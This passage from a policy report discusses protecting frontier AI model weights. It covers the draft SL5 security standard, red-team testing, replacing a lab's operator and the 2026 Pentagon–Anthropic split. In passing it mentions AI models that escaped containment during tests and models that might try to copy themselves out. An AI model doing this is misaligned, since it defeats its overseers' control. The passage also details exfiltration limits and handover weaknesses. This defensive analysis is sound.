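NNSA acted quickly on one of the three by using a different document. In December 2022, three months after the review, it added the duty to check subcontractors to its yearly guidance for contractors. Adding it to the directive would have taken at least two years. This suggests that a sponsor should keep its permanent directive short and put anything likely to change into yearly guidance, which officials have to rewrite anyway.

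NNSA had done even less to secure the computers that control machinery and buildings. Its officials estimated that the sites had more than 200,000 pieces of this equipment, and GAO found that NNSA had not fully adopted any of the six practices for managing it. After three years, officials said their programme was still in its "inception" phase for lack of resources. An AI data centre relies on similar equipment for power and cooling, and a lab that focused only on protecting the weights could easily neglect it.

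### The SL5 standard

The most detailed attempt to write rules specifically for protecting weights is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads. The draft is meant to enable AI labs to withstand the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. A lab would prepare so that it could switch on the full protection within six months of deciding to, but it would not have to adopt that protection now.

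The draft, version 0.1, came out in March 2026. It adds to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so a lab that already follows the catalogue can see what is new. It covers only measures that a lab has to plan years ahead, and these fall into five groups:

- **Network.** The lab's main network has no connection to the outside. Within it, the most sensitive weights sit in a "Weight Enclave", a smaller isolated network in a single building. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave each second.
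- **Buildings.** The rooms follow the construction rules for handling secret intelligence, with shielding against leaking radio signals. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.
- **Chips.** The AI chips keep data encrypted except during computation, resist tampering and run only code that the lab has approved and signed.
- **Staff.** The lab sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. It rescreens people at the lowest level every 18 months and those at the highest every 13. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and at least two must be present.
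- **Suppliers.** The lab inspects hardware for tampering and holds all outside data in a separate area until it has screened the data for hidden attacks.

Many of the draft's requirements prescribe specific measures. An inspector can check, for example, whether the network has an outside connection or whether two encryption devices from different manufacturers protect each link between sites. Other requirements set a goal and let the lab choose the method, such as how its chips should resist tampering. The draft also requires labs to screen data for attacks on AI models, although it acknowledges that no known method works well against a skilled attacker.

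#### The cost in research speed

Several rules in the draft standard would slow research, though Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate by how much. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside the enclave, because all code there must first pass testing and be signed. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, since large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks. To reduce the delay, the draft allows quicker experiments on the wider network, where the code cannot reach the most sensitive weights.

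The limit on outgoing data would restrict large numbers of AI agents far more than human researchers. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the sponsor wants a thief to need at least a year to copy them. The enclave could then send out at most about 63 kilobytes a second, or roughly 16,000 tokens of text. Shared among 1,000 researchers, that is 16 tokens a second each, which is faster than people read. But 10,000 AI agents each writing 100 tokens a second would need more than 60 times the limit.

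This matters because the draft is meant mainly for labs where AI does nearly all of the research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways around the problem, such as removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or moving the systems that need the most data inside it. Both could help considerably but would take time to design.

#### Keeping the standard current

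Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise the draft substantially as labs and agencies respond, but have set no timetable. They plan to match it to the Department of Defense's existing requirements for secret data, and later versions will probably deal more directly with AI models that try to copy themselves out. According to MATS, a research training programme, the group is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, which may show which rules are unworkable before they become binding.

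A sponsor that adopted the standard would have to choose which version its contract cited. If it named version 0.1, the operator's duties would stay tied to a draft. If it named "the latest version", a private group partly made up of AI company staff could change a federal contractor's duties. The sponsor could instead review each new version and adopt the parts it wanted.

A federal alternative may be on the way. A NIST workshop in July 2026 included talks on the SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for a federal standard (NIST, 2026). The same month, NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) as a first public draft. The draft responds to the administration's request for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), but its recommendations are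 not binding.

A government lab would also meet parts of the draft SL5 standard more easily than a private company would. The draft uses private background checks in place of security clearances, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that these checks are enough against a determined state. A federal sponsor could require real clearances. Its operator could use encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the draft requires. The draft lets a lab's own security chief certify its buildings, but the sponsor could send a federal official to do this instead.

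### What changes slowly enough to prescribe

The SL5 draft relies on older documents for many of its rules, and their dates give a rough idea of how quickly each kind of protection changes.

| Protection | Main document the draft relies on | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding against leaking signals | A federal memorandum on test requirements | 1992 |
| Construction of secure rooms | An intelligence community directive and standard | 2010 |
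| Protected cables between buildings | A national security instruction | 2015 |
| Encryption devices | A federal standard | 2019 |
| Checks on suppliers | NIST guidance | 2022, updated 2024 |
| Screening data for attacks on AI | No adequate method exists | |

A wall that blocked radio signals in 1992 still blocks them. But a rule's age doesn't prove that it still works, because the chemical guidance was old too. Thiergart and colleagues themselves think the rules for secure rooms may need a new version for AI data centres.

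Isolation is the best candidate for a fixed rule. A network with no outside connection blocks most remote attacks, whatever software flaw the attacker has found. It does not stop spies, bad suppliers or someone carrying a disk. Staff vetting also changes slowly, because bribery and blackmail work much as they did fifty years ago. Nevo points out that screening might require changes to employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. Laws take time to change, so it makes sense to settle them early.

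The mechanism that limits outgoing data needs to be fixed, but the limit itself needs to be adjustable. If better methods shrank the model to a tenth of its size, a thief could copy it through the same 63-kilobyte limit in about five weeks instead of a year. The contract could require the hardware that enforces the limit and let the yearly guidance set the number.

The sponsor also has to prescribe some things that change over time, because nobody can add them later. Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers have to build in security features before they finalise a design, and that commercial AI chips did not yet meet the SL5 requirements. A sponsor that waited for a test to reveal a weak chip might then wait years for a better one. It would do better to specify the chip early, even though it will sometimes guess wrong.

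Software flaws, login systems and monitoring rules change too quickly for written requirements to specify in detail, so they need to be covered by attack tests. A rule can require the operator to install urgent fixes within 48 hours, but it cannot list the flaws that will be found next year.

### Fixed rules, attack tests or both

| Design | Example | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed safeguards | The operator must limit the data leaving the enclave | The attacker uses a route that the rule does not cover |
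| Outcomes tested by a federal attack team | The operator must stop the team from copying a dummy file | The team is weaker than the real attacker, or finds a flaw that takes years to repair |
| A mix | The operator must install the limit, and the team then tries to get round it | The sponsor has to pay for both and keep both up to date |

Fixed safeguards suit a sponsor with few experts, and the operator knows in advance what it has to do. But safeguards need testing even when the idea behind them is sound. OpenAI had isolation controls and still failed to contain its models, so an inspector who asked only whether the controls existed would have missed the problem.

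If the sponsor relied only on attack tests, a reluctant operator could prepare for those tests and do little else. For example, if the testers always tried to move a large file out of the network, the operator might watch closely for that and pay less attention to its suppliers. The testers are also unlikely to bribe a real engineer or plant a faulty chip at the factory, so vetting and supplier checks would still depend on written rules.

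A mix seems clearly better for a lab that holds frontier weights, and the SL5 draft already allows one. The NIST control behind the draft's limit on outgoing data requires an organisation to test whether someone can get data out, but the draft lets the lab decide how often. A sponsor could require a federal team to run the test every quarter. The mix costs more than either design alone, but the extra cost is probably small compared with the cost of the computing cluster.

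### Whether the government has enough testers

Attack tests need skilled people. If each test took 20 people ten weeks, including preparation and the report, four tests a year would keep one team busy for 40 weeks. The NSA and US Cyber Command, which Nevo wants to lead the tests, could probably supply a team of that size for one lab. Testing every private AI developer as well would be much harder, and the agencies also need these specialists to defend the armed forces and spy on other states.

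The shortage may be worse among the officials who have to act on the results. A study that NNSA received in March 2022 cited evidence that the agency's information management office might be severely understaffed. NNSA's budget request for fiscal year 2023 included only one more person to work on the security of control equipment. GAO reports that officials hoped its review would help them get more money. It is also unclear who would be in charge. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) said in June that no federal agency was responsible for leading the response to an attack on data centres. A sponsor could settle that for its own lab by naming one office to receive every test result, with the power to stop work until the operator fixes the fault.

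AI could reduce the number of people needed. If a small security company could break into OpenAI with Claude's help, a federal team with similar tools could presumably test far more of a network than it could by hand. At a government frontier lab, the team could attack the network with the lab's own model, which would be one of the best tools available. After what OpenAI's models did during their tests, it would be wise to do this on a completely isolated copy of the network.

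## Whether the operator of a frontier lab could be replaced

If a federal attack team copied the dummy file off the cluster in three tests in a row, the sponsor might well conclude that it had the wrong operator, but it would still have to decide whether a replacement was worth the trouble. The operator can make the same assessment, and it has little reason to fear being replaced if that would hurt the sponsor more than help it.

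In the earlier hypothetical of a $20 billion theft, a better operator might cut the yearly chance of theft from 4% to 3%, which would save an expected $200 million a year, or $1 billion over five years. But if the handover raised the chance of theft by two percentage points for a year, it would add $400 million in expected losses. If the handover also delayed research at a cost to the country of more than $600 million, the sponsor would do better to keep its current operator. A theft would change this calculation only if it showed that the operator was worse than the sponsor had thought, because dismissing the operator would not recover the stolen copy.

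### How many bidders turn up

The nuclear sites attract competing bids, though from a small group of companies. GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2023) covers the department's 15 largest competitions from 2015 to 2020, six of them for operating contracts. NNSA ran five of the six, which drew between two and five offers each, with a median of four. The sixth, for Brookhaven National Laboratory, drew one offer, from the company already running it. Department officials generally consider three offers enough.

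Fewer organisations compete for operating contracts than for other work. The six competitions for operating contracts had a median of three participating organisations, whether alone or in teams. The median was eight for the other nine contracts, which were mostly for clean-up and support services.

The same companies also keep bidding. Bechtel, Babcock & Wilcox and Fluor led the three teams that bid for Y-12 and Pantex before the 2013 award, ENR reported. When NNSA next awarded the contract for the two plants, in 2021, Fluor's team won. Bechtel and BWX Technologies, the successor to Babcock & Wilcox's nuclear business, led the losing teams that protested, according to Defense Daily's *Losing Bidders Protest Award of Decade-Long DoE Nuke-Site Management Contract*.

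A company in such a small group can still win contracts after a serious failure. Bechtel was a leading member of the Los Alamos consortium behind the 2014 waste accident. A Bechtel-led team later beat four others for a contract worth up to $3 billion to run the waste repository where the accident happened. Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 33 No. 44* reports that a losing bidder argued that the accident should have counted against the winner, and that GAO, which rules on bid protests, rejected the argument.

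However, teams without an incumbent won seven of the 12 competitions where GAO could make the comparison. Brookhaven is even better evidence that the threat of replacement matters. After the department decided to hold a competition, the incumbent changed its leadership, cut its fee and markedly improved its safety record. Nobody else bid, but the incumbent presumably couldn't be sure of that beforehand. The account comes from the officials who ran the competition and considered it a success, but it suggests that an operator may respond even to the possibility of a rival.

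### How long a replacement takes

NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts* lists when the agency awarded each of its eight current contracts and when the work began.

| Site | Award | Start of contract | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City | July 2015 | October 2015 | 84 |
| Sandia | December 2016 | May 2017 | 136 |
| Pantex | June 2024 | November 2024 | 141 |
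| Livermore | May 2007 | October 2007 | 145 |
| Los Alamos | June 2018 | November 2018 | 146 |
| Nevada | May 2017 | December 2017 | 203 |
| Savannah River | January 2008 | October 2008 | 265 |
| Y-12 | January 2013 | July 2014 | 539 |

The typical gap between award and takeover is just under five months, but the award comes near the end of the process. At Los Alamos, NNSA sought a new contract in October 2017, 13 months before the new operator took over. The old operator had lost its extension over a waste accident that happened in February 2014, four years and nine months before the takeover. The operator was not completely replaced, since the University of California, a leading member of the old consortium, also belongs to the new one, according to Defense Daily's *LANL Prime Is Latest To Have Entire Option Package Picked Up*.

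#### The cancelled award for Y-12 and Pantex

A competition can also fail altogether. NNSA asked for bids to run Y-12 and Pantex in November 2020. A year later it chose Nuclear Production One, a team led by Fluor, for a contract worth up to $28 billion over ten years. Two losing teams protested in December 2021. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 26 No. 20* traces the dispute to a former NNSA employee's move to one of the winning team's subcontractors. The losing teams called the move a conflict of interest.

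NNSA withdrew the award to investigate, without waiting for GAO to rule, and cancelled it in May 2022. In its announcement, NNSA (2022) said it wanted to protect the integrity of the process, and that the two plants now had so much work that each needed its own contract. It did not say whether the allegation was true.

The incumbent, Consolidated Nuclear Security, benefited from this because it kept both plants while NNSA prepared two new competitions. It is led by Bechtel, which had also led one of the protesting teams. A different operator took over Pantex in November 2024, four years after the original request for bids. As of December 2026, the incumbent still runs Y-12 under a contract that lasts until 30 September 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *Y-12 National Security Complex* contract page. NNSA plans to award the next Y-12 contract in 2027.

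An operator facing dismissal would have a reason to protest, because a protest can be worth several years of fees. The sponsor could reduce the risk by screening bidders early for conflicts of interest, but it cannot stop a losing bidder from protesting.

#### A queue for competitions

NNSA now intends to put only one of its eight contracts up for competition every two years. It says that simultaneous competitions leave bidders short of good senior managers and take up too much of its staff's time. NNSA can change the order if an operator performs badly, but operators can otherwise reasonably expect not to face a competition until their turn. The process is also slow. NNSA planned to award the Savannah River contract in 2026, but it announced that August that it was still evaluating proposals and had extended the current operator's contract to September 2027 (NNSA 2026).

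Officials also give up some of their chances to threaten replacement. At Los Alamos, NNSA exercised five one-year options at once, its third such extension at a weapons site that year. Bennet (2026) reports in *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* that in July 2026 the Department of Energy signed a new five-year contract with the existing operator of Argonne, which hopes to build an AI supercomputing centre. These decisions may all have been sensible, since replacing a competent operator is wasteful, but they also show every operator that the incumbent usually stays.

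#### Thirteen months in AI

A weapons plant can wait a year or two for a new operator because a warhead remains useful for decades. If replacing a frontier lab's operator took 13 months, as it did at Los Alamos, and halved the pace of research during that time, the lab would lose six and a half months of research, or most of the seven- to eight-month lead over China that Rosen and Covino estimate.

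The loss could be smaller, because the old operator would keep working during the competition. But its managers would be writing a bid or looking for other jobs, and they would hesitate to start a training run that a successor might get the credit for. If the replacement took as long as it did at Pantex, about two and a half years from the cancelled award to the takeover, several generations of models would come and go before it was complete.

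### Who could run a frontier lab

About five American companies train their own large general-purpose models and might be able to do so for the government: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. A generous count would also include Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. If one of the five already ran the lab, the other four could compete to replace it, though some might not want the job. Contracts to run nuclear sites attract about as many competitors.

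Each AI company that could take over the lab would be a rival, whereas Bechtel has no warheads of its own to improve with what it learns at Y-12. The new operator would gain access to the weights, training records and failed experiments behind a model that might be better than its own, and its engineers could later use the methods they had learned at their own company. After two replacements, three of the five companies would have had this access, so a sponsor that kept changing operators to protect its weights would expose the weights and methods to more competitors each time.

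Rivalry would also give losing bidders many grounds for protest. The dispute over the 2021 award started over one former official at a subcontractor. AI engineers change employers often, so a losing bidder could usually find someone on the winning team who had worked for the incumbent, the sponsor or one of their suppliers.

When it sets up the lab, the sponsor could increase the number of potential operators by having researchers and engineers work permanently for the lab, as they do at Los Alamos. The operator would then mainly need to be good at managing a secure research site, so universities could bid, as could research organisations such as Battelle, which have no frontier models. If the operator were an AI company that lent its own staff to the lab, the lab would lose their skills when the company left.

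#### Whether the staff would stay

According to Oak Ridge Today (2021), the 2021 contract for Y-12 and Pantex would have required the winning bidder to offer jobs to all the current employees it needed, except a few top managers, and to pay the same to those who kept their positions. This requirement works in a town where few other employers need people who can process uranium.

A clause like this binds the new employer but not the employees. An AI researcher who disliked the new management could probably find a better-paid job within weeks, quite possibly with one of the losing bidders. If 200 key people each wanted $1 million to stay through a handover, keeping them would cost $200 million, five times a $40 million annual fee. The sponsor might decide that keeping them was worth it, but it would have to find the money just when Congress was asking why the lab had failed.

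### Walking away from Anthropic

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 is the best recent test of whether the government can give up an AI supplier it relies on. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, and the military used its Claude models to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

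Officials knew that dropping Anthropic would be awkward. In February 2026, a senior official told reporters that no option had been ruled out but that there would have to be "an orderly replacement" (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused, and the president ordered agencies to stop using its products, with six months to phase them out (WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*).

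The department then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days of 6 March, a date given in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), so the deadline was 2 September. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the tools that forces were using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The move was about 90% complete on 10 September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). By early October the move was complete, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC article in Spanish published by Prensa Libre.

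The government replaced Anthropic in about seven months, roughly a month late. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026). He has a commercial reason to say so, but nobody appears to have reported a serious disruption. The courts did not stop the change. In August, a judge in San Francisco found one of the two legal designations against Anthropic unlawful (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026), but in September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

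Replacing the operator of a lab would be much harder. The Pentagon was renting a finished model from Anthropic, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had others ready. Nobody had to take over Anthropic's data centres, persuade its engineers to stay or finish one of its training runs. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Vincent that the mistake had been to rely on a single model, because the industry leader changes every month or even every week. A sponsor that relied on one lab and one operator would repeat that mistake on a larger scale.

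The dispute also shows that a believable threat can fail. Anthropic refused despite an explicit warning and a three-day deadline. The $200 million contract was probably too small to sway a company heading for a stock market listing. But few companies would defend careless security on principle, so an operator might give way on security even though Anthropic did not give way on weapons.

The threat of replacement is also a weaker deterrent to carelessness if an operator thinks it could lose the contract in a political dispute even if it guards the weights well. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic over the terms of use, although Anthropic's models worked. If a careful operator had a 30% chance of dismissal and a careless one had a 50% chance, carelessness would raise the risk of dismissal by only 20 percentage points.

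A sponsor that dismissed an operator over security might also find that the possible replacements had security problems. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent AI security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). OpenAI was one of the companies that had just replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon.

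### How a handover could expose the weights

There is no public record of one operator handing frontier weights to another, so the risks have to be inferred from how computer systems work. The most obvious risk is that two companies have access at once. If each needs 20 administrators to run the machines that hold the weights, 40 people have access during the transition instead of 20. The new administrators get access before anyone has watched them work, and the departing ones may be angry or about to join a competitor.

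Closing the previous operator's accounts is hard. Personal logins are easy to list, but programs on a cluster also use passwords and keys to reach one another, and an administrator who set one up years ago may still know it. Changing all of these passwords and keys at once could stop a training run, so a new operator that wanted to make a good start would be tempted to delay it.

New operators also tend to bring their own monitoring software. Running it alongside the old system gives them two systems to defend, but switching off the old one too early leaves a gap in the logs. Moving the weights to new storage also requires a legitimate transfer of several terabytes, which would set off the alarms meant to detect theft. Someone may therefore silence the alarms for a weekend, and a thief already inside the network could wait until then to copy the weights.

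The handover would be most dangerous after a theft. The intruder might still have access, perhaps through dormant software like that at Oak Ridge in 2011, while the people who knew the network best were leaving. Classified files left Los Alamos in 2006 soon after a change of operator, although one case cannot show that the change caused the loss.

The sponsor could make the handover much safer. It could leave the weights on the same machines and forbid large copies until the old team had gone. It could hold the master encryption keys itself, so that neither company ever had them, and send federal inspectors to account for every login and key before the new operator took charge. Each of these steps would slow the replacement.

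### Smaller threats that the sponsor could carry out

In 2016 GAO urged the Department of Energy to consider options other than extending an operating contract or holding a competition for a similar one, and several of those options would suit an AI lab.

The quickest way to replace the operator is to remove the top managers and leave everyone else in place. This could happen in a week, and the new managers would not need to read the weights. An operator would believe the threat because it would be easy for the sponsor to carry out. But it would frighten the managers more than the shareholders, since the parent company would keep its fee. Replacing the parent company too would give the shareholders something to lose, and the staff could stay, but it would bring back the competition for the contract, the protests and possibly a rival company.

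A reserve operator would save the year or more that a competition takes. The sponsor could choose a main operator and a reserve in the same competition, then pay the reserve to keep a cleared team ready. Fifty people at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, more than the operator's fee at Y-12. The team would have to learn the lab's systems without seeing the weights, and its knowledge would become outdated unless it practised. The reserve would also have a reason to look for the main operator's faults, which could help the sponsor, but it would have the same reason to exaggerate them. If the reserve were another AI company, one more rival would have inside knowledge of the lab. The sponsor's threat to replace the main operator would be believable only after a successful rehearsal, and Congress probably would not pay for a reserve every year at that price.

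The government could run the lab itself for a time. It would already own everything on the site, so it would not need a new law, though it might need one to seize a private company's models. Anthropic warned investors in its October filing that some proposed laws could nationalise frontier systems. But the government has so few people with the right experience that an operator would rightly doubt whether officials could run the research for more than a few weeks.

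Officials could much more plausibly take custody of the weights than replace the operator. Perhaps 20 cleared administrators, some of them from the NSA, could hold the keys and approve each request for access while the operator's researchers kept working. The operator would keep its contract but would need permission to use its own work, which its researchers would hate. For most security failures, this would be a better threat than dismissal because the sponsor could act within days, without seeking bidders or showing the weights to a competitor.

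The sponsor could go further and separate custody from research from the beginning by hiring a security contractor to hold the weights under its own contract. A custodian needs to know about networks, vetting and encryption but not how to train a model, so many more companies could bid, as they do for the Energy Department's other large contracts. Most would have no models of their own. The sponsor could dismiss the custodian without stopping the research, much as NNSA removed Y-12's guard company, and federal administrators could fill in until a replacement arrived.

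Replacing only the custodian is the most believable form of replacement, but the threat puts pressure mainly on the custodian. The research operator could still press for exceptions and shortcuts, and would lose nothing if the custodian gave in. The sponsor would have to counter that through inspection and the fee, and dismiss the operator only if it hid a theft or repeatedly refused to fix known faults. The sponsor would also have to separate the two roles before the lab opened, because an operator that already holds the keys, and whose software assumes that it does, can delay handing them over for a very long time.
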